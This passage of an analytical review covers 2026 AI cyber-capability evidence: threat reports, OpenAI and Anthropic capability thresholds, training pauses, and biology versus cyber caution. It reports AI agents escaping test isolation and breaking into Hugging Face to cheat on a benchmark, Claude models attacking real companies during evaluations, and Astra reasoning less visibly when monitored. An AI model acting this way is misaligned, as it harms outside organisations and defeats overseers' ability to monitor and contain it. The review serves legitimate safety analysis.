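The model's share of the work can't be compared across cases, because only one case has a percentage for it. The success rates aren't comparable either. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, but these were mostly political parties, media outlets and their suppliers, which may be easier to break into than a government ministry.

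Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state groups and lone attackers. Its best examples concern speed. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another theft by the collective, which affected more than 40 companies, AI agents did nearly all the work. But ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it used these tools, so the thefts aren't evidence of a new ability.

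Anthropic adds that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said much the same about the attacks it observed that autumn. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either statement alone, because a developer sees what attackers ask a model to do, while a national agency hears from victims.

Old techniques can still uncover new flaws. The group in Hunan used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in network equipment, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own lab, the group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates, which suggests that Claude made them more capable, but one had already interned at a security company. They may have had the skill to find such flaws without AI, though probably not so many so quickly.

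In the Russian case, when a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Irregular's test scores for evasion had barely moved in a year, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. An attacker can check a file against a security product many times before using it, whereas someone hiding in a live network may get caught after one mistake. Models could therefore help a great deal with disguising malware while remaining poor at staying hidden after a break-in.

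Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

### A lower bound on use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each see only what happens on their own models. None of them can see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Even on its own platform, a developer can miss misuse that looks legitimate. For a month, the hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that give customers' software access to a model, and hid among the real owners' requests.

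The reported cases are therefore a lower bound on misuse, if they are genuine. They don't show how much misuse goes unreported, and they can mislead about trends. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They take this as evidence that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

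Better detection could, in principle, explain the whole increase. As an invented example, suppose there were 1,000 low-risk misusers and 1,000 higher-risk ones in each half of the year, and Anthropic always caught 10% of the low-risk group. If it first caught 5% of the higher-risk group, that group would make up 50 of 150 banned accounts, or 33%. If better detection raised the 5% to 12.7%, the group would make up 127 of 227, or 56%, without any change in the attackers. The real increase probably reflects both better detection and a change in the attackers. Requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered also became more common. Better detection explains this less naturally, though it could still contribute.

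The researchers also selected the 832 accounts for having enough detail to classify, which probably favours busy attackers over people who asked a few questions and left. The risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without a successful attack. A rise in the average score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

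The study is more useful as a record of what attackers asked Claude to do. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had above-average risk scores. In laboratory tests, models could already attack whole networks, but few of these attackers were using them that way by March 2026. Perhaps the models available to the attackers weren't reliable enough, or their existing tools were good enough.

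The case studies are even less representative. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. They can show that at least one attacker got substantial help, but the average misuser probably got less. Developers also have mixed incentives when choosing what to publish, because a dramatic case is embarrassing but also advertises the company's vigilance and the power of its model.

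Uplift is the hardest thing to estimate from these reports. Anthropic tries to assess it from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison group. The hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations with Claude. Anthropic would have observed the same activity whether that person would have got into 12 without Claude (a small uplift) or only 2 (a very large one).

The record up to August also describes what attackers did with weaker models, so it gives little indication of what they could do with the strongest ones. None of the cyber cases in the September report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' safeguards, but the first Fable model had come out only in June, and Anthropic might have missed some misuse.

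### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI was testing several models, which had fewer safeguards than its customers' models have, on ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model working on separate tasks found ways to communicate, used previously unknown flaws to get online, and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

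The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign included about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but had read that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack couldn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

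In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the capabilities seen in cyber tests "do apply in real-world settings". The incident supports this well, because no one had planted a route into Hugging Face, and the models found new flaws in its systems without seeing their source code. Hugging Face also had defenders, which the cyber ranges lacked. Its security team and AI agents detected and contained the intrusion, but only after the attacking agents had collected login details for several production systems.

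The incident is less useful for estimating how often such an attack would succeed or what it would cost, because many agents pooled their work, they used an unusually large amount of computation, and some of the login details they used were already exposed online. The incident also doesn't clearly overturn OpenAI's July finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical. Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data, but the internal model led the break-in, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face's systems count as hardened.

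McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the break-in more of a containment story than an attacker story. He is right that ordinary precautions could have prevented it. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent's unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the warning didn't lead to an adequate response. OpenAI later found that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Poor containment explains how the agents got online, but they still needed considerable skill to break into another company.

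After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and treated harm from a model acting without a malicious user as a separate danger from misuse. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

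### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems across six of those runs. All six used test environments from Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

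Each model reacted differently to signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the systems were real but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. It reasoned that it was still in a simulation.
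- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These intrusions are weaker evidence of advanced hacking skill than the Hugging Face case. Claude found an open connection instead of breaking out, and it used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The intrusions do show that basic methods are enough against some real companies. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the attack.

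Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In a later, fuller assessment, it withdrew much of that defence and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

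That assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed it, even though Anthropic had the transcripts and was specifically looking for break-ins, which suggests that threat intelligence in general can miss incidents. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

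Unlike the threat reports, the July search covered a known number of runs, so it gives a rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The low overall rate may therefore mostly reflect how seldom a test combined an open connection with a task that Claude couldn't solve as intended. The simulation is weaker evidence about the newer models, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

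AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not get online through a configuration mistake.

### From "very low" to "low"

The incidents led Anthropic to change a published risk rating. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk of serious harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The rating for Mythos 5 in June was also "very low", but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its Risk Report of August 14.

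According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised the rating because it was more uncertain after the disclosures about cyber tests, although it believed its formal arguments probably still supported a lower one. This was reasonable, because its pre-release tests hadn't revealed behaviour this serious.

The new rating concerns catastrophic harm from a model's own misaligned actions, not from criminals or spies who misuse it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four threat models moved up in severity, neither above "low". Offensive cyber misuse isn't one of the four, so the report had no cyber rating for the extortion and espionage cases to change. A handful of test runs without a malicious user helped change the misalignment rating.

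## When developers forecast and declared high capability

OpenAI based some of its cyber verdicts on uncertainty, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating. In February 2026 the company began applying High safeguards without proof that any of its models was High, and in August it held back Astra before concluding that the model was Critical. Anyone comparing verdicts over time needs to know which ones were based on findings rather than uncertainty.

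### Five kinds of statement

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The model fails tests that a model above the threshold would pass | Better tools or more attempts bring out the capability |
| Below, but expected to cross soon | The same failures, plus a rising trend | Later models stay below |
| Treated as crossed without definitive evidence | Enough doubt to justify the cost of safeguards | Very little, because the developer hasn't claimed that the model has the capability |
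| Cannot be ruled out | Scores too high to support "below" | A harder test that the model clearly fails |
| Crossed | A demonstration of what the definition describes | Mistakes in the test, or help from people that the developer overlooked |

When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may decide, on the same evidence, to treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI gave this uncertainty as its reason for doing so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. With Astra, it announced the uncertainty in August and released the model almost four weeks later.

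Developers mostly decide for themselves how strong a doubt has to be before they declare high capability. OpenAI comes closest to a standard in its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where it writes that the model has no "plausible chance" of being High in a different category, AI self-improvement. It doesn't say how large a chance counts as plausible.

### The verdicts in order

High and Critical are separate thresholds, so a model can reach High without reaching Critical. The table gives the most important statement for each release.

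| Date | Model | Kind of statement | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below Google's critical level, but might cross soon | General release |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | General release |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, expected to cross soon | Release for coding |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google's critical level, above its alert threshold | General release |
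| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Release for coding |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Release with High safeguards |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High without definitive evidence | General release with High safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold | About 40 organisations |
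| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Below Critical | General release with High safeguards |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below Critical | General release with High safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical cannot be ruled out | Held back |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Below Critical | Vetted defenders |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Crossed Critical | General release on 3 September, with advanced cyber work restricted |
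| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below Anthropic's Tier 2 | Two versions with different safeguards |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Below Critical | General release with High safeguards |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Crossed Critical | A small group of approved customers |

### The forecasts of 2025

Google gave the earliest warning, but it was a weak forecast. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, the company wrote only that a revision in the next few months could possibly reach the critical level. It also sped up its work on safeguards.

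In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI placed the model below the High threshold but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It rated the model below High partly because the model made too many mistakes. OpenAI argued that even occasional errors were incompatible with attacks at scale, which have to work repeatedly.

The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was below High, but its recommendations suggest that it didn't expect this to last. It asked for harder tests and faster investment in cyber safeguards. It also wanted outside testers to draw out the models' full capabilities, which Irregular hadn't fully done with this one. It suggested looking for ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the two routes in OpenAI's definition of High.

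In December, OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High. This was more a planning assumption than a forecast. GPT-5.2-Codex, released the same month, did not reach that level.

### Treating a model as High without proof

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, on similar grounds. GPT-5.4 Thinking had passed OpenAI's "canary thresholds", scores that serve as warning signs, on the CTF set, the consistency benchmark and the cyber range.

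OpenAI chose these tests after studying past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and finding that every one had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It inferred that a model that fails at any one of these should be unable to cause that kind of harm. The inference is sensible for human attackers but weaker for AI, because an attacker can run hundreds of copies of an unreliable model and keep only the successes, at least against targets where failures go unnoticed.

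Adding safeguards can be worthwhile even without proof that a model is High. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost a developer $20 million in engineering and lost sales, and that releasing a High model without them would do $2 billion of harm on average. Adding them is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 1%. A developer that waited until it was nearly certain would accept a large expected loss to avoid a small cost.

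By this reasoning, OpenAI's precaution was less cautious than it looks. It applied High safeguards only once a model had passed all three tests. In November, its own advisers were asking for harder tests and better use of the model by outsiders, so it could hardly have been 99% sure that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High. OpenAI did expand its monitoring and account enforcement for that model, so it had some safeguards in place, though not the full set. But the February decision was a response to strong scores on every test rather than to the first sign of danger.

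OpenAI also applied the rule to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on the consistency benchmark and passed one fewer scenario on the cyber range. OpenAI still treated it as High because it remained above the canary thresholds. That makes sense for safeguards, since a slightly weaker model can be nearly as dangerous, but it means the sequence of classifications doesn't measure progress in capability.

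### Anthropic restricts a model without a threshold

Anthropic made a stricter release decision in April 2026 without a formal verdict on cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations and warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release. OpenAI, facing similar risks, took nearly the opposite approach that month, adding tiers to its trusted access programme and offering approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions.

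In June, Anthropic released a safer version for general use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, calling the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic then kept the two-version approach, releasing its strongest model as Fable with strong cyber safeguards and as Mythos with fewer. This approach lets a company restrict a capability without withholding the whole model. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a capability verdict applies equally to both, but readers cannot tell from it what a Fable user can get the model to do.

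Anthropic made its decision without a threshold, so it didn't have to define one correctly in advance, but outsiders can't tell which future models it would treat the same way.

### Astra, from doubt to finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited expert opinions and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but called the evaluations preliminary and published no scores. It promised to tighten security around Astra, pause work that didn't meet the new rules, and let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

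By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and declared Astra Critical. The evidence had changed since August, but the definition had not. OpenAI cited Astra's results on the fresh version of ExploitBench and the expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system, which came closest to showing what the definition describes.

OpenAI doesn't date the individual tests, so it is unclear which ones led OpenAI from doubt to a finding, or whether some results were already available on 7 August. It also doesn't say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. Nearly all the published evidence concerns exploits, which suggests Astra met the condition about zero-days in many hardened systems.

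Failure in an expert-led trial is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so these attacks could much more easily confirm the suspicion that the model was Critical than dispel it. If they had failed, OpenAI would probably have had to keep treating the model as possibly Critical.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI's accounts from August and September describe several pauses in training, which began for different reasons, though news coverage often described a single pause. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

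| Work that OpenAI stopped | Timing |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July; a limited, more secure route reopened fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks after the break-in |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
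| Large reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra | Held for longer; a large run restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* presents the pause as following the evidence about Astra, and OpenAI encouraged this reading on 18 August by giving both the break-in and that evidence as reasons for its wider slowdown. OpenAI explained more clearly in September that the pause gave it time to isolate its research systems and expand monitoring, while the doubt about Astra led to stricter rules for work on that model.

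OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new rules used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored all training and evaluation runs that used tools.

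OpenAI never stopped work on Astra completely. Its framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards, but in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it concluded that Astra was Critical, it had written the safeguards and restarted the large run. The precautionary statement led OpenAI to put safeguards in place sooner, but a formal finding on 7 August would have required a fuller stop under the framework.

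Anthropic didn't follow with its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails already prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That argument is weaker against a short delay for safeguards than against an open-ended halt, because a competitor can make only limited gains in a few weeks.

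### Why OpenAI judged the release acceptable

OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, but the company had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delay to the pause after the break-in and to extra time spent on safety. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the company shows that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting without permission.

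To assess malicious use, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It then tested whether attackers could get the necessary help from Astra through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of those prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data, so memorization of training examples can't fully explain the result.

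A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection by itself. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of finding one that worked within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore relies on further layers that watch for harmful content, block it, and flag accounts for review. Four private testing organisations attacked the whole system with more information than ordinary users have, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, added protections against them, and continued testing.

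The case on unauthorised actions relies first on Astra's better behaviour. In tests designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, Astra never attempted one, and it never tried to bypass an automated reviewer that had denied it permission. OpenAI also extended live monitoring to customers' use of the model, so it can stop a task when it detects a serious problem.

This second layer has gaps. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it can't automatically stop some requests that arrive without a lasting conversation record. Astra has also become harder to monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed the model to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Even without being told to hide, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught it much less often. A monitor that could also see the model's actions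 caught every attack. The customer-facing system also checks actions, which is reassuring for blatant attacks like this one but less so for subtle ones.

AISI, an outside tester, didn't have time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

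OpenAI's case is strongest on casual misuse, where several layers of safeguards would have to fail. It is weaker on persistent, well-funded attackers and on rare unauthorised actions, because a few weeks of testing can easily miss both. OpenAI therefore restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI admitted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. According to Fortune, those with early access included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

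Outsiders can't check the standard OpenAI used to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI published a summary of the internal Safeguards Report that its advisory group and leadership used to reach the decision. The summary shows that the safeguards had improved, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk or specify what level would have been too high.

### Verdicts after Astra

When OpenAI assessed the smaller GPT-6 models, it could compare them with Astra, which it had rated Critical. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Sol broke only one target, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra broke ten. OpenAI found no clear overall improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and its advisory group decided there was enough evidence to place GPT-6 Sol below Critical.

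This comparison is reasonable, but it carries over any mistake in the July conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It also depends on how many tokens each model used. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol reached 22.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3%, but GPT-5.6 Sol used far more tokens. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol did better. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might therefore get better results from GPT-6 Sol than its top score of 22.1%.

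OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in November. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, one of its trusted access programmes. Shao attributes the restriction to concern that malicious users could greatly strengthen their attacks with the model. Astra has the same rating but is on general release, protected by refusals that would defeat the purpose of a model built for security research.

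The August release of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows the same separation between capability and access at a lower level. OpenAI released this less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted defenders while still holding back Astra. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI's framework governs capability and doesn't determine who gets access. Loosening a model's restrictions can increase the help users receive without changing the model's cyber rating.

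### What the precautionary wording blurs

Three days after OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities". The eSecurity Planet headline later that month described Astra as "nearing" the threshold. OpenAI had claimed neither, and its statement was consistent with Astra being well past the threshold or some distance below it.

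OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity capability as Critical and argued for releasing the model because safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. In September, Axios instead described Astra as the first model to pose a Critical cybersecurity risk. Calling it the first of any model is too broad, because OpenAI doesn't rate its competitors' models on this scale.

OpenAI has also blurred the distinction between treating a model as High and assessing it as High. In its July card, it said it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In the August announcement about Astra, it described the same model as "assessed at" High. Sol's results may well justify the firmer wording, but readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had confirmed High capability in February, when it explicitly said it lacked definitive evidence.

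Once a developer has applied High safeguards, it also has less reason to find out whether the model really is High, because the answer no longer changes what it has to do. Evidence about the threshold is still useful to governments deciding on rules and to companies deciding how urgently to improve their defences. A developer could keep the benefits of precaution and avoid much of this problem by publishing with every verdict its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and, separately, the safeguards it is applying.

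### How the forecasts turned out

In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that models would cross its High threshold for cyber capability. Seventy-nine days later, in February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but this only partly confirmed the forecast because OpenAI said only that the model might have crossed the threshold. Better evidence came later in 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 Linux flaws. That is hard to distinguish from automating the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which is part of the definition of High. The forecast had very probably come true by the summer, and perhaps by February.

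Google's 2025 warning hadn't come true by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level. That doesn't make it a bad warning, because an alert threshold set high enough to avoid every false alarm would probably trigger too late. But Google warned only of a possibility, so the outcome couldn't have proved it wrong and provides little evidence of Google's skill at forecasting.

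The doubt about Astra became a finding in 25 days, and AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later supported it. One case is too few to show how often such doubts are justified. None of these statements included a probability, and "the near future" has no end date. A forecast such as a 70% chance that a model would cross High by March 2026 would have let outsiders score its accuracy.

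The forecasts were most useful for giving developers time to prepare. The advisory group's November recommendations gave OpenAI more than two months before it first needed High safeguards. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI described those safeguards as the product of a months-long effort. It had much less notice with Astra. In July, OpenAI judged that its strongest model was below Critical. A month later, it was writing the safeguards for a Critical model while part of that model's development was paused.

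## Why cyber was treated less cautiously than biology

OpenAI's first precautionary High rating was in biology. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High without proof that the model had crossed that threshold. Seven months later, it did the same in cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic had taken a similar step in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

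The ASL-3 filters and monitoring applied only to assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, which incidentally helped protect its hacking capabilities from theft too. Anthropic had outlined its plans for such safeguards in October 2024, so it had seven months to prepare them.

| Date | Model | Biology | Cyber |
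|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | No formal threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Below High |
| August to December 2025 | GPT-5 series | Treated as High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as able to help make known weapons, but below the threshold for novel ones | Tier 1, below Tier 2 |
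| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High, below Critical | Critical |

Anthropic's system cards reflect the same division. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed its cybersecurity tests separately from the tests under its scaling policy. The Mythos 5.1 card covers biology in the chapter on that policy and cyber in a separate chapter, where Anthropic judges cyber under its compliance framework.

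This affected the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the biology threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty about a model's cyber capability didn't by itself require Anthropic to do anything.

### How OpenAI's definitions and tests widened the gap

The delay at OpenAI is harder to explain. OpenAI has tracked both fields since 2023, when it defined catastrophic risk the same way for each. Its 2025 framework is stricter about cyber in one respect, since at the High level it requires protection against a model's own harmful actions in cyber but not in biology.

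But the two High thresholds describe different kinds of ability. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A chat assistant might do that by answering questions. OpenAI's two examples of High cyber capability both involve automation, which usually takes an agent that can work alone for a long time. Models could answer expert questions before they could work alone for that long, so even a company equally cautious about both fields would probably have reached the biology threshold first.

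OpenAI widened the gap by interpreting its test results more cautiously in biology than in cyber. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology even though every model it compared scored below the median human expert on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. In cyber, GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below High because it missed one of three thresholds.

OpenAI required a model to pass every cyber test before it took precautions, reasoning that past attacks causing severe harm had needed all three of the skills it tested. Its four biology tests overlap more, since they all deal with troubleshooting or practical laboratory knowledge, so failing one is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous capability. Even so, the rule made OpenAI less cautious in cyber than in biology, where it could take precautions when a model's scores were mixed.

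### Which reasons developers gave

Developers have stated some reasons for treating cyber and biology differently. Outsiders have inferred others, which fit what the companies did but which the companies didn't give as their reasons.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| A biological attack could kill far more people | Stated by Anthropic; OpenAI describes the risks in similar terms |
| Cyber harm can often be repaired | Reconstruction |
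| Software can be patched, while bodies cannot | Reconstruction, though close to Anthropic's stated point about defence |
| Legitimate cyber work is common and needs the same skills | Stated by both, mainly as a reason to limit restrictions |
| Cyber ability is easier to measure, so waiting costs less | Reconstruction |
| Skilled attackers already exist | Reconstruction, related to OpenAI's requirement that a danger be "net new" |

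### Deaths and repair

Anthropic says its policy focuses on "the most dangerous categories of weapons", meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In its framework, OpenAI warns that a novel biological threat could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". It also warns that hacking military or industrial systems could cause a catastrophe, but gives no death toll for cyber.

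A much less likely attack can still have the higher expected death toll if it would kill far more people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a million people, and a 50% chance of a cyberattack that kills 100. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the biological attack and 50 from the cyberattack, although the cyberattack is 5,000 times as likely. The weakness of this argument is that the answer depends almost entirely on a probability like 1 in 10,000, which nobody can measure.

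The premise also fits the Critical level better than the High one. OpenAI's warning about millions of deaths concerns novel agents, which belong to Critical. OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorism using known agents, which could be terrible but isn't obviously worse than the most damaging cyberattacks. High was the level at which OpenAI treated biology and cyber differently in 2025.

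A cyberattack can kill people by disabling hospitals. For example, an attack might disable a region's hospitals for two weeks, during which they would normally treat 20,000 emergency patients. If delays raised the death rate among those patients from 2% to 2.5%, 100 more people would die. That would be severe by the standard OpenAI uses for its legal duties, but far below the one in its Preparedness Framework. To kill 2,000 people, an attacker would have to disable hospitals in 20 such regions, perhaps with an exploit that spreads by itself.

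Repair also undoes less of the harm when an attack hits a hospital or a power grid. Restoring a hospital's records from backups doesn't bring back patients who died while the system was down. An electricity company can often restart its network within hours or days if the attacker only switched equipment off. Replacing large transformers that an attack has physically destroyed can take many months, and people who depend on powered medical equipment or electric heating can't wait that long.

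OpenAI's own framework weakens the argument that cyber warrants less caution because its harms can be repaired. The company tracks a danger only if its harms would be felt immediately or no feasible remedy could prevent them. OpenAI tracks cyber, so it must believe that cyber harm meets this test. But immediate harm is enough to meet it, so OpenAI could still believe that a biological attack would be harder to recover from.

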